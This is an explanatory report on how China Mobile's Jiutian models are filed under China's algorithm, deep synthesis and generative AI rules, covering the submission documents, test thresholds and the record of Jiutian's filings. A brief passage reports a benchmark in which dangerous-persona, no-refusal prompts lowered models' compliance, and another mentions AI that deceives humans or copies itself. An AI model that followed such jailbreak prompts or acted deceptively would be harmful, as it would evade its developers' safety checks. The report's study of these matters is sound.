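# How China Mobile's Jiutian AI models were filed under China's generative AI rules

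## Jiutian and the rules that require filing

Jiutian is a family of AI models from China Mobile, a telecom operator that China's central government controls. A company that offers such models to the public in mainland China must submit them to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews the submission and publishes a number for it. This procedure is called filing (*bei'an*, 备案). Two kinds of filing run in parallel, and there is a lighter local procedure, registration, for applications that call a model that already has a number. The requirements for each Jiutian product depend on what it does and who can use it.

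China Mobile reported 1,011 million mobile customers and 457,000 employees in its 2026 interim report. Its parent, China Mobile Communications Group, held about 68.67% of its shares on 30 June 2026, and public investors held the rest. The parent is a central state-owned enterprise, which means that the central government owns it and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), a government body, supervises it. The listed company in turn owns provincial operators such as Fujian Mobile, Guangdong Mobile and Shanghai Mobile, which ET Net's *Company Information* lists as separate, wholly owned companies.

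China Mobile uses the name Jiutian for many models. The Fujian newspaper Haixia Dushi Bao reported in *"AI+" Upgraded Again* (2025) that the company presented three of them in April 2025: an upgraded multimodal model, a model for structured data and a reasoning model. They were for customers in industry, energy, government and finance. Developers also build on Jiutian models. *Digital Intelligence Lays the Foundation* (2025), from the same newspaper, describes a medical question-answering system made by further pretraining and fine-tuning a Jiutian base model. The system was already in use at Peking Union Medical College Hospital and elsewhere. China Mobile's MoMA platform gives access to more than 300 models, including Jiutian, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, according to Xinhua's *China Mobile Appears at the 2026 MWC Shanghai Exhibition* (2026), so an app with China Mobile's name on it may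 not run on Jiutian.

### The three sets of rules

The filing duties come from three sets of rules that the CAC issued jointly with other ministries. The oldest, the *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* (2021), took effect on 1 March 2022. Despite their title, the provisions cover algorithms that generate content as well as those that recommend, rank, filter or schedule (Article 2).

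Article 24 requires a provider to file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must enter its details in the CAC's online system, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. It must report any later change within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service. Under Article 25, the regulators have thirty working days to accept a complete submission, issue a number and publish it. *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, reported that in practice the process took two to three months in 2023, because companies often had to correct their documents. A provider that fails to file risks a warning and, in serious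 cases, a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and an order to stop updating information on the service. Only the order would hurt China Mobile, which took in 538 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

The CAC's *Provisions on the Management of Deep Synthesis in Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect in January 2023. They cover algorithms that generate or alter text, images, audio or video, which Chinese law calls deep synthesis. Article 23 lists question-and-answer dialogue as an example, so chatbots are included. Article 19 extends the duty to file to service providers, which offer deep synthesis to users, if their services meet the public opinion test. It also requires technical supporters, which supply the technology behind someone else's service, to file "by reference to" the same rule. China Mobile may therefore have to file for a model even if it never deals with the model's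 end users.

Article 13 of these provisions also requires app stores to check an app's filing and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Xie and Zhao write that one leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023 and cited the deep synthesis provisions to the apps' developers.

Two weeks later, on 15 August 2023, the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) came into force. Article 2 limits them to services that provide generated content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Balance and Development*, attributed the change to public comments and expected it to reassure companies that wanted generative AI for their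 own staff.

Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services that meet the public opinion test to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and complete the algorithm filing under the 2021 rules. The Library of Congress' *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) describes providers, in its English summary, as applying to the CAC for the assessment. The Chinese wording does not specify who receives the assessment or what it must contain.

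Whether a service must file depends largely on the public opinion test, which none of the three texts defines. Lawyers borrow a definition from security assessment rules that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018. Those rules cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming, mini-programs and similar services, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people for a particular activity. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time doesn't fit this definition neatly, but commentators read the test much more broadly in practice. Xie and Zhao thought that an audience of unspecified users could be enough, and Wang and Yang, in *AI Compliance in Practice (1)*, advise companies that any information service for the public may qualify. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), who compared the Chinese and British systems in *Understanding the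 Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, go further and conclude that in practice filing applies to all public-facing AI services, including APIs that users can reach.

All three texts remain in force. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), also of Han Kun, describe them in *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations* alongside newer rules on labelling AI content, ethics review and human-like AI companions. China had not yet passed a general AI law in July 2026, when Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) reported that the government had called for faster drafting.

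### How one article led to two filings

The CAC runs a separate filing for generative AI services and cites the Interim Measures as its basis, but the Measures don't provide for one. Article 17 mentions only the algorithm filing.

The security assessment is probably what links Article 17 of the Interim Measures to the generative AI service filing. When the Measures took effect, Xie and Zhao observed that there were no detailed rules yet for assessing generative AI, and that the phrase "relevant state provisions" might cover more than the 2018 rules. A procedure developed later. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration* cites Article 17 as the legal basis for "large-model filing", its term for the generative AI service filing. The company submits a security assessment report and other material to the provincial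 CAC office, which reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the national CAC reviews it again and issues the filing number.

Pi and colleagues call the outcome a "de facto dual registration system" and find no explicit legal basis for the consultations and tests that local offices conduct offline. They explain the split by what each filing examines. A company with a dual filing holds both an algorithm filing, which concerns a service's effects on its users, and a generative AI service filing, which concerns the underlying model, including its training data and how far its developer can control it.

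The Interim Measures do not use the term "registration" (登记, *dengji*) either. The CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing (September to October 2026)* (2026) describes it as the procedure for an application or function that directly calls a filed model, through an API or by other means. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the generative AI service filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration. Lawyers now treat the two as alternatives. Xie and colleagues, for example, write in their summary of the Interim Measures that a service must complete "filing or registration".

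| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The algorithm behind a service | A public generative AI service | An application or function that directly calls a filed model |
| Where it appears | Article 24 of the 2021 provisions; Article 19 of the deep synthesis provisions; Article 17 of the Interim Measures | CAC practice under the Interim Measures | CAC practice under the Interim Measures |
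| Who handles it | National and provincial CAC, online | Provincial CAC, then national CAC | Local CAC office |
| Assessment | Self-assessment report on the algorithm | Security assessment report and tests | No security assessment report |
| Result | Filing number | Filing number | Launch number |

The sources disagree on who handles registration. Guangzhou's guide describes a single route for large-model filing and registration that ends with the national CAC, whereas the CAC assigns registration to its local offices. The CAC runs the system, so its account is safer to rely on.

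### Four uses of a Jiutian model

If China Mobile opened a Jiutian chatbot that generates text for the public, the Interim Measures would apply. On the broad reading, the chatbot would also meet the public opinion test. China Mobile would then need a dual filing, made up of a generative AI service filing and an algorithm filing as a deep synthesis service provider. Calling the product a trial would not reliably avoid these filings, since Xie and Zhao warn that even a closed or invited test can count as a public service once it has enough users. If the chatbot imitated a human personality and maintained an emotional relationship with its users, the rules on human-like companions, in force since July 2026, would require a further security assessment. Xie and colleagues place ordinary customer service and work assistants outside those rules.

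A model that China Mobile uses only internally, as it might to predict faults at base stations or draft reports for its engineers, needs neither filing nor registration. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts such use, and the two older sets of rules apply only to internet information services. Article 2 does not limit the number of internal users, so an assistant for all 457,000 employees would still seem to be exempt. The exemption depends on how the model is used, so it would end if the same model began to answer subscribers' questions.

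Sales to business customers are much harder to classify. Article 22 of the Interim Measures counts a company that supplies generative AI through an API as a provider, while Article 2 exempts anyone who does not serve the domestic public. Xie and Zhao classify these sales by how the customer uses the model. Under their approach, a bank's supplier is probably a provider to the public if the bank uses Jiutian in a help window open to everyone, but probably not if only the bank's analysts use it. The medical system is a real example of how similar the two cases can be. Doctors who draft reports with it are a closed group, but a hospital that opened the question-answering function to patients would be offering it to the public, and the exemption would no longer apply.

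The algorithm filing requirement covers more business sales, because Article 19 of the deep synthesis provisions includes technical supporters. Xie and Zhao read it as applying to companies that supply the underlying model as well as to those that build applications. China Mobile therefore probably needs an algorithm filing as a technical supporter for any Jiutian model on which its customers run public services. It is less clear whether a model that serves only closed groups needs one, since a hospital's internal tool, for example, may not be an internet information service.

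China Mobile also has a commercial reason to complete the generative AI service filing even where the law does not clearly require it. Its customers can use the lighter registration route only if the model they call already has that filing. Xie and Zhao expected customers in finance, telecoms and healthcare to start asking their suppliers for proof of compliance.

The last case is a provincial subsidiary, say Fujian Mobile, whose app calls Jiutian and can be downloaded by any resident. Fujian Mobile is a separate company and offers the service, so it is the provider. If the Jiutian model has its generative AI service filing and the app calls it directly, Fujian Mobile can register the app with the local CAC office instead of making its own generative AI service filing. The app must display the model's name and filing number. As Article 19 is worded, Fujian Mobile must also make an algorithm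 filing, because it is itself a deep synthesis service provider. The CAC's announcement does not say that registration replaces the algorithm filing.

Slightly different facts would make this answer less certain. If Fujian Mobile fine-tuned the model on its own data, the app might no longer "directly" call a filed model and might need a full filing. The CAC's announcement does not define "directly". If the app sent its requests through MoMA, which can route them among several models, the displayed number might belong to DeepSeek or Qwen and would not be evidence about Jiutian. If the parent company operated the app and the subsidiary only marketed it, the parent would arguably be the provider and could rely on its own filing, though none of the three texts has a rule for corporate groups.

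### What state ownership changes

None of the three texts gives state-owned companies an exemption, a separate procedure or an additional duty. The Interim Measures and the deep synthesis provisions define a provider as an organisation or individual that provides the service, regardless of who owns the organisation. The only passage about ownership, in Article 23 of the Interim Measures, concerns foreign investment.

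Pi and colleagues write that the Chinese system applies to "private enterprises and companies". They are contrasting it with a British register for government bodies, and the phrase makes sense if it means companies as opposed to the state administration. The rules do not support reading it as a statement about who owns the companies. On paper, at least, China Mobile has to file on the same terms as a private developer. The legal texts do not show whether officials treat the two alike in practice.

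China Mobile does have duties that many private AI developers lack, but they come from other sources. Article 23 leaves existing licensing rules in place. Duan and colleagues noted in 2023 that no law required a licence for generative AI itself, but a company using it in value-added telecom services or online video still needed the licence for that business. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also assesses the security of new internet services at telecom operators, under industry standards that go back to 2016. Xie and Zhao add that the police handle assessments under the 2018 rules. A single Jiutian service might therefore deal with three authorities, and neither the ministry's assessment nor the police's can replace a CAC filing.

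As a state-owned company, China Mobile also leads AI Huanxin, a national open innovation platform that SASAC and other ministries guide, as China Daily reported in *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025). Jiutian is also on a list of ten major achievements of central state-owned enterprises, according to China Mobile's *2024 Sustainability Report*. Both suggest that Jiutian has standing in state industrial policy, but neither is a criterion in the articles that require filing.

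## What must be submitted and how the model is tested

A public Jiutian chatbot would need an algorithm filing and a generative AI service filing, and the second takes far more work. The Interim Measures do not describe how to complete the service filing. Official guidance, a national standard and interviews with lawyers supply most of the detail, but they cover only the general requirements for applicants. China Mobile does not appear to have published its own submission.

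### From the form to the filing number

Companies usually complete the algorithm filing first, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise that draws on interviews with several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Under Guangzhou's guide, the company enters its own details online, waits for the regulator to accept them and then enters those of the algorithm. It supplies a letter of commitment, a statement on how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text that the CAC will publish.

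The self-assessment follows a template that depends on the type of algorithm. Pi and colleagues compared the templates and found that both of those for generative AI cover risk mitigation, users' rights, model security and data security, but only the one for service providers also covers the wider content environment. China Mobile would therefore fill in different templates for a Jiutian chatbot and for a Jiutian model that it supplies to business customers. Baidu did this with its Ernie model, which according to Bit Wise has one algorithm filing for the consumer app and website and another for products sold to companies.

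Guangzhou's guide divides the generative AI service filing into six steps. The company notifies the provincial CAC office and obtains a form. It prepares the documents required by the form and the assessment criteria, then runs its own assessment and sets up test accounts. In the fourth step, it submits everything to the provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the model. If the office is not satisfied, the company corrects its documents or adjusts the model according to the office's comments and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office sends the file to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again, carries out a technical review and issues the filing number. A company that fails at this last step has to start the filing over.

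Jiutian's file would go through the office of the applicant's province, which for China Mobile's headquarters is Beijing. Local practice varies, and Shanghai issued its own procedure on 30 April 2024, as Mok (2024) records in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), the city "recommended" a Mercedes-Benz assistant, which several national authorities then reviewed. Some of Bit Wise's sources thought provincial offices tested models themselves, while others thought they only forwarded documents. Both may be true in different provinces, so Jiutian's route could have differed from Guangzhou's on this point.

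Guangzhou's guide sets no time limit for either review, and the limit in the 2021 provisions applies only to the algorithm filing. Bit Wise warns that some companies may have to repeat testing and adjustment for a long time.

### What goes into the file

Guangzhou's guide lists the documents. The *Compliance Filing Guide for Generative AI Services*, by Cui Xinglu, Fan Yiying and colleagues, has nearly the same list but omits the privacy policy. Neither guide gives much detail about what the documents must contain, so companies turn to the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The table combines the list with the standard's requirements.

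| Item | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Filing form and background information | The company, the product's functions, the algorithm, the training data and the way the company reviews content |
| Security assessment report | The company's own assessment of its training data, model and safety measures |
| Service agreement | Intellectual property risks in generated content, and who is responsible for them |
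| Privacy policy | The personal information that the service collects and its purposes |
| Data annotation rules | Objectives, formats, methods and quality measures for labelling training data, with separate rules for safety |
| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000, with weekly updates |
| Test questions | At least 2,000 general safety questions, 500 that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer, with monthly updates |
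| Test accounts | Accounts with the provider's extra content filtering and accounts without it |

The two kinds of account let officials compare the bare model with the product users would see. A chatbot can look safe because a keyword filter catches its bad answers, but officials would see those answers through the unfiltered account.

### The standard's risks and pass marks

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so companies have no formal duty to follow it, but in practice they have little choice. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration work, and Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for the generative AI service filing. China Mobile's parent company, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek all helped draft it.

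The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, pornography, and harmful false information. Nine involve discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information, which is the field of the hospital system built on Jiutian.

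The checks begin with the training data. A company must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means the first 29 risks. It must then filter the remaining data. The assessment includes a manual check of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images, and an automated check of at least 10% of the total.

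The keyword and question banks also have minimum sizes for individual risks. Each core-values risk needs at least 200 keywords and each discrimination risk at least 100. In the main question bank, each risk in those two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other fourteen needs at least 20. The bank of questions that the model must answer covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics altogether.

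| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, manual check | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, automated check | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | 2 in every 100 |
| Generated content, manual check | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Generated content, automated check | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
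| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

Suppose China Mobile tested a new Jiutian chatbot with 1,000 questions drawn at random from a bank of exactly 2,000. The model would pass this test if no more than 100 of its answers contained any of the 31 risks. In the refusal tests, it would be given 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer, and it could make up to 15 mistakes on each set.

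The 90% mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk separately. If the bank had only the minimum of 50 questions on inciting subversion, about 25 of them would be in the sample. The chatbot could fail all 25 and still pass if it gave no more than 75 bad answers elsewhere. A provincial office seems very unlikely to accept such a model, so the pass marks are probably a minimum for the company's own report and don't cover everything officials look for.

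The standard also defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before any other processing. The allowance of 100 bad answers therefore applies to the model's unfiltered output, and the provider's filters are supposed to catch many of those answers before they reach a user.

Of these figures, only the 90% mark is in the standard's requirements. The refusal rates, the overall pass marks for training data and the sizes of the banks come from an appendix of reference methods.

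### The earlier texts that applied to Jiutian

The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, so its thresholds do not show what an earlier Jiutian filing had to meet. TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, released the standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as TC260-003 on 29 February 2024. Under that document, providers are to assess their services against its ninth chapter when they file and to submit the report. TC260 had posted a draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), on 11 October 2023.

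The February 2024 document was therefore the official benchmark for a Jiutian filing that the CAC completed between March 2024 and October 2025. Before that, companies had only the non-binding draft. For a filing completed in the first weeks of this period, China Mobile would probably have started preparing its own assessment from the draft, because that assessment comes before both official reviews.

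The main pass marks in the February 2024 document are the same as in the later standard, so the worked example would come out much the same way. The February document has three tests of generated content instead of the standard's two, because it separates keyword checks from checks by a classification model. The sizes it gives for the keyword and question banks are recommendations, and missing them does not change the report's overall conclusion. Three people have to sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. A company could also report that it met the requirements only partially, if it explained why.

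The 2024 document also required providers that built on someone else's foundation model to use one that had been filed, which gave developers a reason to ask whether Jiutian had been. Providers, including China Mobile, also had to assess the supply chain for their chips and software. The October 2023 draft did not include that requirement, so an assessment based on the draft might not have covered the supply chain.

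### Content security and dangerous capabilities

Bit Wise found no official information on what the officials' tests contain, but everyone interviewed who had experience of them agreed that content security was central. Content security here means whether the model produces text or images that the state considers illegal or harmful.

In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark built on the 2024 document to test 20 models with 2,303 questions in Chinese. Most of the questions came from a test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the requirements. Five of the eleven international models, including models from the Claude and GPT families, reached the compliance threshold. Chinese models did better on average. The gaps were widest on core socialist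 values and the constitution, and much smaller on commercial violations.

The same study suggests two reasons to be cautious about a passing result. Three legal experts who judged a sample of 249 questions agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the count of bad answers depends partly on who is judging. Results also depend on how the questions are worded. When the researchers told the models to adopt a dangerous persona and forbade them to refuse, average compliance fell from 97% to 91% for the Chinese models and from 89% to 61% for the others. The national standard doesn't specify how adversarial its test questions should be.

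The testing requirements barely cover dangerous capabilities. Under the February 2024 document, providers should pay attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and consider whether a model might help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document contains no test for any of these, and none of the 31 risks in the 2025 standard concerns such capabilities or losing control of a model. The standard does require checks for backdoors and monitoring for malicious inputs, but these are ordinary security measures. A question about making a weapon could still appear in the refusal bank under terrorism or illegal content, but a refusal would not show whether the model had the knowledge.

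A filing number for Jiutian is some evidence that the model met Chinese content rules when officials reviewed it, but not that anyone measured what an attacker could do with it.

### Registration or licensing

Scholars disagree about how much control the filing gives the state. Bit Wise quotes two who reach opposite conclusions. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports lawyers' observation that many AI companies merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes that regulators came to treat the process as something closer to licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model's safety satisfied them. (In this debate, "registration" means notifying the regulator. It is not the local procedure for apps that call a filed model.)

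On Zhang's account, Jiutian's filing number would show little more than that China Mobile had submitted its documents, whereas on Sheehan's it would show that officials had examined the model and allowed it to launch.

The 2024 interviews support Sheehan, at least for the generative AI service filing. Lawyers who had guided companies through it told Bit Wise that officials received test accounts before launch and that a model could go through several rounds of fine-tuning until the CAC was satisfied. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. The government publishes only successful filings, so the failure rate is unknown. The Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of 305 Chinese models had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutes that may never have applied.

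These interviews are the best evidence of how the procedure works in practice, but the lawyers interviewed are few and unnamed. They contradicted one another on some points, and the procedure was changing at the time.

Pi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 by a different method. They compared the Chinese system's official documents and public entries with those of Britain's register of government algorithms, and classified the Chinese system as approval before market entry. In China, a company can't lawfully launch a service that requires filing until it has a filing number. British central government bodies have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024, but no regulator checks the records, and a body that publishes nothing can still use its tool. In a 2022 record for a tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse, the police promised an impact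 assessment before deployment. The assessment had not appeared by 2025, and the record did not show that the police had put the tool on hold.

Britain, however, publishes far more than China about each tool, including its data, design and risks. The CAC's public entries for algorithm filings give little beyond the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, its purpose and the filing number. Only the regulator and the company have the test results. This secrecy also limits the comparison, because Pi and colleagues worked from public material and could not easily observe how Chinese officials verify a submission or whether they have the capacity to do so properly.

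Sheehan's reading is more convincing for the generative AI service filing, because officials can hold up a launch until the company changes its model, and Beijing's government described the Mercedes-Benz assistant as "approved for operation". Zhang's description better fits the algorithm filing, which Bit Wise's sources regarded as relatively easy and largely a formality.

Local governments also pay companies that complete the filing process. According to the *Compliance Filing Guide*, Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area pays 1 million yuan for a new generative AI service filing, and Hangzhou pays up to 500,000 yuan, depending on the company's testing and related costs.

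### Duties after the number arrives

Companies with an algorithm filing under the deep synthesis provisions should show its number prominently on their website or app and link to the public entry. Guangzhou's guide makes displaying the generative AI service number optional. However, the CAC's notice of 17 March 2026 requires live products to show the model's name and its filing or registration number in a conspicuous place or on the product details page, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Users of a public Jiutian app should therefore be able to find out which filing it relies on.

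Providers must also label generated content, such as images and videos, in line with national rules. Pi and colleagues write that regulators added the labelling requirements to the existing filing procedures in 2025, so applicants now have to address them before launch.

Besides the duty to report changes to the filed information, the 2025 standard calls for a new in-house safety assessment after an important model update. It does not define "important", so China Mobile has some room to decide when a new version of Jiutian needs another assessment.

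## The record of Jiutian's own filings

China Mobile launched its Jiutian large model on 12 October 2023. BCC Research's *China Mobile Ltd*, a short company profile, is the only source found that dates the model's dual filing. It gives the year as 2024 but no month. China Daily and the research firm Trivium China also report that Jiutian has filings. None of the three sources gives a filing number or names the company that filed, so both remain unconfirmed.

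### From the launch to the dual filing

China Mobile set up the Jiutian team in its research institute in 2013 to work on automated customer service and data analysis, according to the company's *2023 Sustainability Report*. The team trained the 2023 model on more than two trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and added specialist knowledge of eight industries.

China Mobile first offered the model only to selected industry leaders and said it would later open the platform to all companies, as Global Times reported in *China Mobile unveils 'Jiutian' generative AI model* (2023). China Ocean Shipping and China Railway Construction were early supporters. This limited launch may not have required a generative AI service filing, because the Interim Measures exempt models not offered to the mainland public.

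Some uses came closer to the public before the year ended. China Mobile's report describes a pilot of a customer service model, both online and as an aid to human agents. In Heilongjiang province, a Jiutian model for government work supported a conversational assistant and a search tool. The aid to agents looks like internal use, but the online service and the Heilongjiang assistant could have needed both filings if subscribers or residents could question a generative model directly. The report doesn't specify who had access, and its passage on Jiutian mentions no filing.

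Official review of a newly developed model usually takes two to five months, according to *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 public records up to November 2025. If China Mobile applied at launch, a review of that length would have ended between December 2023 and March 2024. That fits BCC Research's date, but there is no evidence of when China Mobile applied. The month matters because the testing guidance changed at the end of February 2024.

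A dual filing is complete only when both numbers have been issued, and the CAC publishes the two kinds of filing in separate lists. It released a list of generative AI services on 2 April 2024, according to DataGuidance. It released the algorithm filings in batches, which Digital Policy Alert tracks in *Published Third CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* and later notices. The third batch appeared on 5 January 2024, the fifth on 11 April and the seventh, with 487 algorithms, on 5 August. BCC Research calls Jiutian's second filing a "Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm" filing, which matches the title of these lists.

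There is firmer evidence that the filings existed by April 2025. For *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Trivium China copied the CAC's records up to that month into a spreadsheet and found "a series of registrations" by China Mobile for Jiutian. (Trivium uses "registration" for both kinds of filing.) The word "series" suggests that China Mobile filed several Jiutian algorithms or services, though the article doesn't list them.

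### What Jiutian's entries would settle

The article does give both filing numbers for another state-backed model, PengCheng Mind, from a national laboratory in Shenzhen. The service number, Guangdong-pengchengmind-20240124, combines a province, a model name and what appears to be a date. The algorithm number, 440305532159901240017, doesn't include the model's name, but its first six digits are the official code for a district of Shenzhen.

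DataGuidance and Trivium China describe the fields in the public lists. The last three rows apply mainly to algorithm filings.

| Field | What it would settle about Jiutian |
|---|---|
| Model or algorithm name | Whether China Mobile filed its general language model or a narrower one, such as the customer service model |
| Filing entity | Which China Mobile company is responsible for the filing |
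| Place | Which office probably handled the file |
| Number | Whether the number that an app displays belongs to this entry |
| Approval date | Whether Jiutian was ahead of other state-owned companies' models |
| Description | What the algorithm generates, and for what purpose |
| Business or consumer use | Whether China Mobile filed as a technical supporter, a service provider or both |
| App or website | Which consumer product uses the algorithm |

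The variety of names makes Jiutian hard to search for in the lists. China Mobile's 2023 report mentions a "general base language model", a foundation model called Zhongqing and five industry models, all under the Jiutian brand. A case study by Shenzhou Kuntai, a server maker that helped build China Mobile's data centres, uses the name "Jiutian natural language interaction large model" (九天自然语言交互大模型). This sounds like a description of a chatbot and is a sensible search term, but the case study contains no filing data. The two parts of a dual filing may also have different names, since one is for a service and the other for an algorithm.

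The research institute could plausibly have made the filing, since the Jiutian team worked there, but the parent group or the listed company could also have made it. Each is a separate legal entity, so a search for only one could miss the entry.

It is also uncertain whether the file went through Beijing's office, as the general procedure would suggest. Three of the service numbers that Trivium China prints begin with "ZhongYangQiYe" ("central enterprise"), where others have a province. They belong to PetroChina's Kunlun, State Grid's Guangming, and Qianran, an air travel model from a company under the civil aviation regulator. Central state-owned enterprises may therefore have had their own filing route, or the CAC may only have labelled their filings differently. Jiutian's number would show which label it received.

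### The claim to be first

In July 2025, China Daily described Jiutian as the first model from a central state-owned enterprise to receive "dual certification" from the CAC. BCC Research makes nearly the same claim but uses the term "dual filing". The similarity suggests that both come from one Chinese statement, probably from China Mobile, and that "certification" is a loose translation of *bei'an*. Neither quotes such a statement, and China Mobile's original wording has not been found.

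The claim compares Jiutian only with models from other central state-owned enterprises. Global Times reported that 11 Chinese models, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, already had approval for public release by the end of August 2023, six weeks before Jiutian's launch. PengCheng Mind's service number appears to date from January 2024, but its developer is a national laboratory, not a central state-owned enterprise, so it would not count as a rival. Trivium China makes a different claim, that Jiutian was the first foundation model released by a central state-owned enterprise. That could be true even if another company completed its filings sooner.

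The claim would be false if another central state-owned enterprise completed both filings before China Mobile did. If the eight digits after "ZhongYangQiYe" in the three models' numbers are dates, Qianran's number dates from 20 June 2024, Kunlun's from 9 August and Guangming's from 22 October. Jiutian was ahead of all three if it completed its dual filing before 20 June. If it finished later in the year, the answer would depend on when the other models received their algorithm filings, which Trivium's article doesn't report.

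Qianran's number ends in 0001, Kunlun's in 0002 and Guangming's in 0006. These endings look like a running count, which would make Qianran the first central-enterprise model in the series. Jiutian could still have been filed earlier under a number in the older format, because the service numbers from 2023 and January 2024 in Trivium's article lack these four digits.

China Telecom's Xingchen and China Unicom's Yuanjing are the most obvious rivals, since both companies are also state-owned telecom operators with large AI programmes. Neither Trivium China nor Qian gives filing dates for them. The Haibi Research Institute (2026) compares general-purpose models from four state-owned companies and mentions a CAC filing for a third rival, China Electronics Technology Group's Xiaoke, but doesn't date it. The claim that Jiutian was first is therefore plausible but unverified. The approval dates in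 Trivium's spreadsheet would largely settle it.

Even if the claim is true, "dual certification" overstates the achievement. A certificate normally means that an assessor has checked a product against a published standard and vouches for the result. The algorithm filing is largely a formality, and for the generative AI service filing, officials mainly test for prohibited content. "Dual" also suggests an extra distinction, but a company normally needs both filings to offer the mainland public a chatbot built on its own model. Being first among central state-owned enterprises would show that China Mobile moved early, but not that Jiutian was better or safer than later models.

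### Later models

China Mobile has released many Jiutian models since 2024. The JT4.0 generation followed the three models that the company presented in April 2025. Haibi's comparison of August 2026 describes this generation as two models trained entirely on Chinese chips. One is a language model with 35 billion parameters, the values that a model learns in training. A multimodal model, JT4.1, is aimed at mines, petrochemical plants and other industrial sites. By Haibi's count, China Mobile has also developed more than 50 models for particular industries.

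The rules on changes only partly settle whether the original filings cover these models. A company must report changes to an algorithm filing, and Xie and Zhao note that this duty applies to technical supporters as well as service providers. A filing includes the provider's name, the service's form and field of use, the algorithm type and the self-assessment report. If China Mobile used JT4.0 to run an existing chatbot, most of these details would stay the same, but the company would probably have to revise the self-assessment because it describes the risks of a particular algorithm.

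The rules give even less guidance on whether a generative AI service must be filed again after a change. Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions changes only for the algorithm filing. The national standard calls for a new safety assessment after an important update but does not say that the company must file again.

In practice, developers rarely seem to file again. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry. If the CAC treats Jiutian the same way, JT4.0 could operate under the 2024 filing and never appear in the lists under its own name. Its absence would not mean that China Mobile had broken the rules, but the 2024 filing would not be evidence that officials had tested JT4.0. Qian counts three China Mobile models in the service records up to November 2025 but doesn't name them, so one or two could be later Jiutian models that were filed separately.

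The old filing would be less likely to cover a new kind of output. If China Mobile filed a text chatbot in 2024 and later let the public generate videos with Jiutian, the original tests would not have covered the video training data or output, so a new filing, or at least a new review, would seem necessary. JT4.1 may not raise this problem, because a model that analyses images from a mine for the operator's staff serves a closed group and may produce only text.

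### Open-weight releases

China Mobile has also published several smaller Jiutian models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Opper's *China Mobile*, a software vendor's catalogue page, lists the JT-Math, JT-Coder and JT-DA lines, each with eight billion parameters.

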